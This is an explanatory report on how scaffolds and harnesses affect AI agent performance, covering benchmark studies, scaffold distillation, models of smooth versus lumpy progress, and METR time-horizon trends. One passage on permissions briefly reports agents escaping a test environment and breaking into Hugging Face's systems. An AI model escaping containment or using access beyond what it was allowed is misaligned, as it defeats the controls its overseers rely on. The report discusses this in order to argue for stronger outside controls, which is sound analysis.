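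Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models with mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.0 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points (8 tasks) with the strongest. That drop could be chance, because 13% of outcomes changed in Liu and Han's reruns, which would be 39 of these 300 tasks.

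Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode most helped those in the middle of the series. It hardly helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, and its lead with the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make reliable use of a complex scaffold, while a strong one can solve many of the tasks without it.

Ramp, a financial software company, tested models both in their own harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a terminal. GPT-6 Luna's score fell from 52.4% to 42.6% in the generic harness, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 67.8% to 71.2%. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) plots the change in score for 13 models against their scores on a general intelligence index. The stronger models tended to lose less, and the index accounted for about 30% of the variation in the change (p = 0.051).

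That relationship is weak. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, 42 and 41, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Each model also started from a different harness, so a small loss may reflect a poor original harness rather than a strong model.

In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), Naresh Jain tested whether a harness makes agents more reliable on a single realistic job by having them build the same web service with and without one. The harness contained exact specifications, worked examples and ways to test the result. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), an AI agent's summary of the article, gives results for ten runs of each model in each condition. GPT-6 Sol passed all 178 acceptance tests in every run, with or without the harness. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed them all in 3 of 10 runs without the harness and in all 10 with it. Luna's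 failures were mostly small departures from the specification, such as the wrong status code for an order that had timed out.

The harness also changed which model was cheaper to use. It raised the cost of an attempt with Sol from about $0.41 to $2.68, with no benefit. Luna with the harness cost about $0.27 per successful run, a third less than Sol without it. *Fragments* (2026), from Martin Fowler's website, similarly reports that software developers find harnesses make weaker models useful. Jain's experiment is weaker evidence about the limits of strong models, because Sol always completed the job, so the results can't show whether a harness would help it with a harder one.

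### Growing gains on harder tasks

Hu and colleagues got a different result on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a program from scratch that matches the behaviour of an existing one. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models did consistently better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the full set of 200, each family's strongest model scored 7 to 9 points higher in both OpenCode and Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. On GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied jobs that use existing software projects, OpenCode likewise helped only models above a certain strength.

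Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out which ones helped. Dedicated tools for finding, reading and editing files raised the ProgramBench score by 4.6 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sub-agents with jobs specific to the benchmark, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. But compressing the history lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed requirements that the model needed later. General-purpose sub-agents also lowered both models' scores.

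The useful components seem to have corrected how much the model investigated before it wrote any code. When one agent had to recreate jq, a data-processing program, it ran the original 133 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 25% of the tests. In the harness with all the added components, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, it had investigated too little in mini-SWE-agent, and that harness increased the runs from 3 to 45 and the pass rate from 62% to 75%.

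Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the prediction of shrinking gains directly and registered it before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds. The first was a simple loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls. The second had the model write a full plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model.

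On GAIA's easiest questions, the choice of scaffold mattered less for Anthropic's stronger models, as predicted. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest. On the next level of difficulty, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus answered 56% of these harder questions correctly with the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

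There are two reasons to discount the 28-point gap. First, a connection fault ended many runs with Anthropic's models, and these figures exclude those runs. If they are counted as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. Second, the simple loop had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search function, and it had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared a set of tools and improved on the loop by similar amounts with Opus (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds), so the tools may explain much of the gap.

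Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, as Hu and colleagues did. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan does some of what the reasoning mode would have done. Part of Opus's gain may therefore come from restoring an ability that Anthropic had already trained into it.

### How both predictions can be right

Simple arithmetic can produce both patterns. Suppose a model must get all k steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability q, independently on each attempt. Alone, it completes the task with probability q^k. With a scaffold that checks each step perfectly and allows one retry per step, the probability is (1 − (1 − q)²)^k.

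| Chance of getting a step right | 10 steps, alone | 10 steps, scaffold | Gain, points | 100 steps, alone | 100 steps, scaffold | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 66.5% | 55.7 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 90.4% | 55.6 | 0.0% | 36.6% | 36.6 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 99.9% | 9.5 | 36.6% | 99.0% | 62.4 |

When the model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, the scaffold's benefit falls from 56 percentage points to 9 on the short task but rises from 37 to 62 on the long task. For a task of any given length, the benefit first grows as models improve and then shrinks.

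The measurements roughly fit this pattern, even though real steps aren't independent and real checks aren't perfect. With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode's lead on SWE-bench Pro rose and then fell. On easy GAIA questions, the gap shrank as Anthropic's models got stronger, but not on harder ones. GPT-5.5 also fits the pattern, because it gained only 6 points on the harder questions and already answered about 76% of them in its worst scaffold.

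Cotra's comparison with the mathematician therefore seems to apply to tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and Sutton's lesson to tasks that models have nearly mastered. If people give each new model longer tasks than the last, scaffolding can keep adding capability on the new tasks even as it becomes unnecessary for older ones.

### How a model absorbs its scaffold

Models can also need a scaffold less because their developers have trained them to do the task it helps with. Hu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the small gains on bug repair, which the industry has worked on for years.

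Suppose the login agent's scaffold makes the model find the faulty code, write a plan, edit the file and run the tests before finishing. A developer can train a later model to do this unaided by having it imitate the scaffolded agent. The developer runs the agent on thousands of bugs, keeps the transcripts that end with a working repair, and removes the scaffold's instructions from them. Fine-tuning then adjusts the later model's weights so that it generates the remaining text, including the plan and the command that runs the tests.

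The developer can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to fix bugs with real tools and gets a reward when a repair passes the tests. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, even if they don't follow the order the scaffold's designer intended. Guo and colleagues describe growing efforts to make these practice environments resemble the settings where people will use the agent. Others reuse records of agents' past work as training signals.

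When a new model absorbs a scaffold, the developer discards the parts that told the old model how to work, such as reminders to plan, fixed sequences of steps and workarounds for mistakes that the new model no longer makes. This saves the tokens that these instructions used on every task, but it makes the working method much harder to inspect and edit. The engineers' work on the old scaffold isn't entirely lost, because a better scaffold produces more successful transcripts, which can help train the model that replaces it.

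### When a model of the same size falls short

Training a model to imitate scaffolded runs can fail to replace the scaffold, even with plenty of data. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, put a small model inside a scaffold, recorded the runs and trained a model of the same size to reproduce them without the scaffold. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, and the scaffold searched through moves that the model rated as promising. In another task, the model generated correctly nested brackets, and the scaffold let it back up when a checker gave its progress a low score. The trained copies performed well below the scaffolded originals, and more recorded runs, longer training and different recording formats did not close the gap.

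Gai and colleagues propose that a model may be unable to represent the whole computation even though it can perform every step. They prove a version of this for a route-finding problem. Given a map of N places joined by one-way roads, the task is to decide whether any route leads from one chosen place to another. The proof goes as follows:

1. Inside the scaffold, the model only has to answer whether a road leads directly from one place to another, which it can look up on the map. The scaffold keeps a list of the places it has reached and explores outwards from them. It needs at most N² such answers to solve the problem.
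2. Without the scaffold, the model has to decide from the whole map. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about its numerical precision, a circuit whose depth stays constant as the map grows can reproduce its answer. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve.
3. A very short chain of thought doesn't get around this limit. If its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the number of possible chains stays manageable. For example, with an alphabet of two symbols and an input of 1,023 symbols, a chain of log₂(1,024) = 10 symbols can take only 1,024 forms. A circuit can check all the possible chains side by side, which adds just two layers.
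4. Route-finding is one of the hardest problems in a class called NL, which covers what a certain idealised computer can solve with very little memory. If the model could solve it for every map, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that it doesn't, but nobody has proved this.

The theorem is about maps of unlimited size and a model that answers almost at once. It doesn't rule out that a larger model, or one that reasons at length, could absorb the scaffold, and in the experiments both size and longer reasoning helped. Gai and colleagues tried copies with 0.1 million to 11.5 million parameters, and the largest eventually outperformed the scaffolded original, which had 0.68 million. On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a model without a scaffold matched the scaffolded version once it had learned to write out 19 of the steps. A copy the same size as the original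 could also match a simpler scaffold that deleted a few symbols after an error and tried again, at least on problems like those in its training.

They then repeated the test with Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. The model solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% in a scaffold that combined its attempts over 85 calls. After training on the scaffold's transcripts, its single-response score levelled off near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap after the same training, though a larger model presumably starts out better at mathematics. All the trained models learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning, which lets a model find its own method, might work better.

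This obstacle may be temporary for a company that keeps training larger models. But when a model takes over the scaffold's work, that work still requires computation, which moves from many short calls into a bigger network or a longer chain of thought.

A heavily trained model can still benefit from a scaffold if the scaffold is large enough. Gai and colleagues tested the same kind of scaffold on QED-Nano, a small model already trained intensively to write mathematical proofs. Scaffolds with up to seven calls did not clearly improve its results, but a scaffold with 40 calls did.

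### What has to stay outside the model

*The Answer to the Harness Question* (2026), an essay on Daniel Miessler's website, divides a harness into what the user wants and how to get it done. Training can take over much of the "how", but it can't provide information about what a particular user wants today, or several other things an agent needs.

The login agent needs the current version of the website's code, a password for the server and a computer to run the tests on. A later model may be much better at using these, but its weights can't contain a file that the programmer changed this morning. A company could fine-tune a model on its private records, but the model's knowledge of them would soon be out of date, and it might reveal them to people who aren't allowed to see them.

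Permissions have to stay outside the model for a different reason. The software that executes commands has to enforce them, because a rule against deleting the customer database must hold even when the model makes a mistake or ignores its instructions. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for personal assistants that enforces permissions by stopping the agent before a risky action until the user approves. Guo and colleagues likewise expect short sequences of behaviour to move into the model while the surrounding software keeps providing access, stored state and safety controls.

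This part of the scaffold may even have to grow as models improve. Shaket (2026) argues in *Agent harness engineering* that better models need stronger harnesses, citing agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Red Hat, which published the article, sells this kind of infrastructure, but the example supports the argument. A model that can plan its own work needs fewer instructions, but it can also do more damage with the same access. Someone at each company still has to decide what the agent may see and do, and a better model doesn't necessarily make that decision quicker.

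## How many small improvements add up to steady or uneven progress

New models bring large, infrequent improvements, while scaffold changes bring mostly small, frequent ones. Whether the small changes make progress faster, smoother or both depends on how much of their benefit remains after the next model is released.

### A release every six months

Suppose an index of capability, with no upper limit, starts at zero. A developer releases a new model every six months, and each model adds 12 points over the previous one. Between releases, engineers improve the scaffold, which adds 1 point a month.

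If each new model absorbs the scaffold's gains, the agent reaches 6 points by the end of month six, and the new model raises it to 12. Engineers bring it to 18 over the next six months, and the following model raises it to 24. Progress still averages 2 points a month, the same as with no scaffold work, but it is smoother because each release adds 6 points instead of 12. The agent is also on average 3 points, or about six weeks, ahead of the bare model.

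If the scaffold's gains persist instead, the new model adds its full 12 points to the agent's existing 6, and the index jumps to 18. Average progress rises to 3 points a month, but the jumps are still 12 points.

Real models probably fall between these cases. If a new model absorbs a share s of the gains, the jump is 12 − 6s points and the average speed is 3 − s points a month.

| Case | Index before and after the first release | Jump | Points a month | Jump in months of average progress |
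|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold work | 0, 12 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Model absorbs all the gains | 6, 12 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Model absorbs half the gains | 6, 15 | 9 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| All the gains persist | 6, 18 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

The last column compares jumps with the average rate of progress. By that measure, scaffolding makes progress somewhat smoother even when its gains persist, because a 12-point jump is less unusual on a steeper trend.

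One release could contribute much more than the others. Over three years in which all the gains persist, six releases of 12 points each add 72 points and the scaffold work adds 36, so each release accounts for 11% of the total. Five of those releases and the scaffold work together add 96 points. If the sixth release added 24 points instead of 12, it would account for 20% of the three years' progress. A release of 48 points would account for a third, and one of 96 points for half.

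The exceptional contribution could also come from the scaffold. GLM 5.1 gained 52 points on a bug-repair test when a full connection let it edit files directly. If one month's scaffold work added 52 points to the index instead of 1, that work would account for a third of the three years' progress and add more than any single release.

### When the total varies little

Suppose progress over some period is the sum of n independent contributions, each with an average size μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far contributions typically fall from the average. The expected total is nμ, but the total's standard deviation is only σ√n, because above-average contributions partly cancel below-average ones. The standard deviation is therefore σ/(μ√n) as a share of the expected total. If σ equals μ, this share is 100% for one contribution, 50% for four and 10% for a hundred.

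Dividing the same expected progress into more pieces makes the total more predictable, but it doesn't change the average speed.

Fluctuations cancel less when contributions rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the variation for a hundred contributions is 33% instead of 10%, and adding more contributions never brings it below about 32%. Scaffold improvements are probably somewhat correlated, since a new model can make many of them useless or more useful at once.

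Progress is also less steady when improvements differ greatly in size. Among a hundred equal improvements, each accounts for 1% of the total. If the second largest is half the size of the largest, the third largest a third, and so on, the largest accounts for 19%. If sizes instead fall with the square of the rank (a quarter, a ninth, and so on), the largest accounts for 61%, and the pace of progress depends mainly on when it arrives.

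Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a similar argument about innovation on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A single innovation can make a big difference to one firm's product, but nations grow more steadily than firms because they combine the work of many firms. Hanson argues that an AI with near-human ability at almost every economically important mental task would be closer in scope to a nation than to a product, so no single innovation should matter very much to it.

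### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpy innovation

Progress is "lumpy" if much of it comes in a few large pieces. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long debated how lumpy AI progress is. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges from 2008 onwards. They mainly disagreed about whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, which is more likely if a single insight can produce a large gain.

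Hanson gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that a team build computer tools and then use them to build better ones. By 1968, his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. This is a single case, and it doesn't show what the team would have achieved with more money.

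Robin Hanson's broader evidence comes from research on innovation, which he says finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he says that the largest jumps in the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 were a small fraction of the total improvement. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias gives a less even example from software. A program for the board game Arimaa gained about 400 points in a year on the Elo scale, a rating of playing strength. Two changes contributed about 80 points each, or about 40% of the gain together, while a few contributed 25 to 35 each and many contributed less.

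Hanson also uses citations to measure how lumpy research is. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields have almost the same distribution. Hanson argues that if machine learning were unusually dependent on a few great advances, its citations would be unusually concentrated too, and he expects that they aren't. He acknowledges that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, in which case every field would have the same distribution however unequal its advances were. He considers this unlikely, but it is a serious weakness, since an advance worth a thousand times as much as another need not get a thousand times the citations.

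Yudkowsky draws some of his evidence from biology. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his Overcoming Bias account of their 2011 debate, Hanson reports Yudkowsky's argument that humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees points to powerful improvements in brain design. Hanson replied that humans' main advantage was culture, which brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, such as language. But if culture has such a threshold, a series of modest changes can still produce a large jump when the last of them crosses it.

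In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) used DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as an example from AI. The program learned Go by playing against itself, without human games or hand-made features, and reached a superhuman level in three days. Its design was also simpler than that of earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky stressed that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and become stronger. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing professionals.

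Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquake sizes are distributed, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind before the world ended, and Hanson offered the citation test as one answer.

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple, general method can replace many specialised parts. But Go has exact rules and a program can practise it without limit, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, so AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about a coding agent that needs a company's private files and permission to change them. The two views roughly match the two cases in the six-month example. New models will replace scaffolding and absorb its gains if most of it resembles human Go knowledge, but those gains will persist if most of it resembles Hanson's complementary tools.

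Hanson's argument about smoothness doesn't show that progress is slow. In the interview with AI Impacts, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He reasoned that if the average estimate is two centuries and AI arrives in one lump, there is a 1-in-200 chance of it each year. If progress is smooth, the wait would be perhaps 10% longer or shorter than expected. Smoothness therefore reduces the uncertainty around an estimate of the average rate, but it can't correct the estimate if actual progress is much faster.

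### Whether an incomplete set is useful

Hanson argues that a big idea usually needs many small, complementary ones to make it work, and that this smooths progress. A reader commenting on the post uses the first nuclear bomb to argue the opposite. The bomb required many small improvements, none of which increased the explosive yield on its own, but the yield jumped from zero to 22 kilotons when engineers combined them.

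These examples differ in whether each part is useful without the others. A better boiler improves a locomotive even if the wheels are old, but a partly built nuclear bomb doesn't explode. Agents can be like either one. A coding agent that can edit files is useful even if it can't run tests, but one that can run tests but not edit files can't complete any repairs. The rule for sums assumes that each contribution adds something by itself, so it applies much better to the first agent than to the second.

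Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) considers whether AI systems will consist of separable parts. Eric Drexler, who writes about future technology, had proposed that advanced AI could be a collection of narrow services, often from separate firms. Rohin Shah, one of his critics, agreed that such systems would probably come first because they need less computation, but he expected a single system trained end to end to eventually outperform them on most tasks. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts.

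Hanson replied that people had long overestimated how easy it is to build enormous firms and large software systems with little internal structure. Firms tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their main decisions and buy the rest. By analogy, developers would gain most from combining the parts of an AI system that need close coordination, and could leave other parts separate.

### Why interdependent parts improve more slowly

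McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, show mathematically how connections between parts affect progress. They model a technology as n components, each with a cost, and the technology's total cost is the sum. In the simplest version, changing any component also changes d − 1 others, so d components change together. Innovation proceeds by trial and error:

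1. Choose a component at random.
2. Identify the cluster of d components that change with it, including the component itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them all.

Suppose each attempt to improve an independent component draws a new cost, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the new cost is kept only if it is lower. If the current cost is c, an attempt succeeds with probability c, and a success halves the cost on average. Each attempt therefore reduces the cost by c × c/2 = c²/2 on average. Improvement slows as the cost falls because successes become both rarer and smaller. If the cost starts at 1, its average after t attempts is 1/(1 + t).

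Once the cost has fallen to 0.1, an independent component has a 10% chance of improving on the next attempt. Two linked components that each cost 0.1 improve only if their new costs add up to less than 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2²/2, or 2%. For three linked components, the probability is 0.3³/6, or 0.45%. A change that improves one part usually makes another worse, and the more parts have to change together, the less often the change lowers their total cost.

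After many attempts, the total cost falls in proportion to t^(−α), where α = 1/(γd). The number γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and is 1 in the table.

| Components that change together (d) | α | Remaining cost after doubling the attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 1/2 | 71% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 1/3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
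| 4 | 1/4 | 84% | 16 times as many |

For comparison, studies of real technologies often find that cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. The total number of parts doesn't appear in the formula. A technology with a hundred parts eventually improves at the same rate as one with ten if the same number of parts change together, though it may take longer to reach that rate.

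In most real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can improve through any cluster that contains it, but in the long run the smallest of those clusters determines how fast it improves. The slowest-improving component limits the whole technology, so the size of that component's smallest cluster replaces d in the formula. McNerney and colleagues call this size the design complexity, d*.

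Design complexity affects how fast a technology improves, and the number of components that tie for slowest to improve determines how smooth that progress is. In simulations of a seven-part design where four components tied, the total cost fell fairly steadily because their separate improvements averaged out. In another design, one component improved more slowly than all the rest and came to account for most of the cost. The total then stayed flat for long periods and fell sharply whenever that component improved.

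The theory of McNerney and colleagues can be applied to an AI agent, although they did not study AI. Replacing the agent's model may require changes to the prompts, tool descriptions, memory and checks, while editing a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. In that case, the model can improve only through a cluster that contains the whole agent, which makes the model the only bottleneck. That implies long quiet periods with occasional large improvements, much like the releases in the six-month example. Standard interfaces would let engineers replace a test runner or a model without rewriting everything around it. The clusters would then be smaller, progress would be faster, and one component would be less likely to dominate.

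This comparison has several limits. The theory assumes that innovators try changes at random, while engineers use what they know about the design. It also assumes that the connections between parts stay fixed, although engineers often improve a technology by rearranging them. The formula gives progress per attempt, not per month. Editing a prompt takes minutes and training a model takes months, so a scaffold can go through far more attempts in a year, and its parts may improve quickly even if they are closely connected.

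McNerney and colleagues proposed testing the theory by comparing the design complexity of different technologies with their historical rates of improvement, though they noted that γ would be hard to measure separately. A 2017 empirical study, *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, compares technological domains such as electrochemical batteries and flywheels. Performance improves exponentially in these domains but at widely varying rates, and the study's conclusion is that interactions slow improvement.

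### Jumps in the history of technology

Historical records show more directly how often one advance dominates. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, talking to personal contacts and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes. Its researchers then looked for metrics that had usable data and seemed likely to contain jumps. They finished studying 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship size to superconductors, and left around fifty suggestions unfinished or untouched.

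The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress it represented on a linear or exponential trend, and excluded points with fewer than two predecessors. They called a jump robust if they judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend. A jump from a sparse or noisy trend might only mean that they had misjudged the trend.

| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
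|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Ten years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 |
| A hundred years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Some of the largest jumps came from using a different physical process. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of its trend, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 put message speed 2,085 years ahead. Others came from a decision to build something much bigger. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structures. Some jumps also came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The maximum temperature at which materials superconduct jumped 140 years ahead of its trend in 1987, and around that time its rate of increase went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

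Other well-known advances caused no jump equal to even ten years of progress. AI Impacts found none in the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none in image-recognition errors when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition in 2012, though that comparison used only two years of earlier results.

Jumps seem to be less common in metrics that are closer to a product's purpose. Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in 16 metrics for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Six metrics were closer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton ginned per person per day, and they contained two jumps, both of less than a hundred years' progress. Nuclear weapons show a similar contrast, because they were not clearly an advance in energy released per dollar. Broader measures may average out changes in individual features, but six metrics are too few to establish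 this.

Whether a change counts as a jump can also depend on the assumed trend. The researchers found 17 jumps in two measures of the size of Royal Navy ships when they assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when they assumed hyperbolic growth, which accelerates faster than exponential growth.

Large, robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound on the base rate for similar technologies, because the researchers had looked for abrupt changes. The researchers may still have missed some jumps, since they examined certain trends only over short periods. Even in this sample, large, robust jumps contributed 14% of total progress in the average trend, which supports Hanson's view that most progress comes in smaller pieces. In trends with at least one such jump, the average share was 38%, so Yudkowsky's pattern also occurs.

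The ten-year threshold suits slow trends better than fast ones. In the six-month example with full absorption, the index rises by 24 points a year, so a release would have to add 252 points instead of the usual 12 to put the index ten years ahead of the trend. A release that added 36 points would put it one year ahead. That could disrupt the plans of a company that relied on the old rate, but the release wouldn't appear in the count.

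## What the measured trends show when scaffolds change

Published benchmark scores show how fast AI agents have improved and how large the steps were, but each score reflects a scaffold as well as a model. A rising trend may therefore include gains from better scaffolds, and a change of scaffold partway through can look like a sudden improvement in the models.

### Which scaffold a trend assumes

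Evaluators who follow agents over several years can run every model in the same scaffold, give each model the best scaffold available at the time, or switch scaffolds partway through. In the invented example below, a developer releases a model every six months, and the time horizon in a simple loop doubles with each release. Engineers also build better scaffolds, which eventually double the horizon of any model.

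| Month | Horizon in the simple loop | Best scaffold multiplies it by | Horizon in the best scaffold | Horizon if the evaluator switches in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2 hours | 1.5 | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 18 | 8 hours | 2 | 16 hours | 16 hours |

The horizon doubles every 6 months in the simple loop and every 4.5 months in the best scaffold, because the scaffolds contribute one extra doubling over the 18 months. An evaluator who switches in month 12 gets the same average rate but records a fourfold step between months 6 and 12, although the models only doubled in that time and the best available systems improved by a factor of 2.7.

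If the best scaffold had doubled every model's horizon from the start, the first two trends would have the same slope. A scaffold changes the measured speed of progress only if its benefit grows or shrinks over time.

A fixed scaffold makes models easier to compare, but it can hold back later models trained to work differently. The best available scaffold is closer to what users get, but evaluators may put more effort into finding it for some models than for others. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original paper on time horizons and less on the rest, and it treats the paper's figures as reasonable lower bounds.

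### METR's time horizons

METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, runs an agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The scaffold can vary between models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and correct spurious failures.

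In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and changed the software that runs the tests. The table shows how many days the best models' horizon took to double.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although most of the models were the same. The two figures since 2019 match partly because METR kept its old estimates for pre-2023 models. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise, and only a small share to the new software.

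Better scaffolds could in principle explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. A doubling time of 89 days gives 4.1 doublings a year, compared with 1.9 for a doubling time of 196 days. To account for the difference, scaffolds would have had to multiply the horizon by almost five every year.

METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over two other scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and uses further model calls to rate them. METR then recalculated the models' time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million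 tokens barely changed its result.

METR also compared its old and new testing software by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. In the new system, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, and both models' success rates were significantly lower. GPT-4o's change, the larger of the two, was only a factor of 1.5. ReAct is also an old design, published by 2023. If it still does as well as a product that Anthropic optimised for its own models, better scaffolds can hardly have caused most of the growth in METR's horizons.

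However, METR's tasks may suit simple loops, since they are self-contained and software can score them. Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help when there was no user.

Measuring capability by time horizon may explain some of the apparent acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons rose through this easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so the trend may look steeper in that period than it should.

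Horizons have kept growing quickly since then. METR's January 2026 estimates were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. This implies a doubling time of 113 days. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised some recent estimates by up to a fifth, but lowering the Opus 4.5 estimate by 20% only lengthens the doubling time to about 130 days. Both horizon estimates have wide error margins.

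By then the suite had only 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. After that, the suite could no longer show whether progress had slowed, continued at the same pace or jumped.

METR released an assessment on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required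 judgement. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

In actual work, agents also fall well short of the horizons in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

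Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The rate has changed little since. In a later analysis, it found a rise of 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year.

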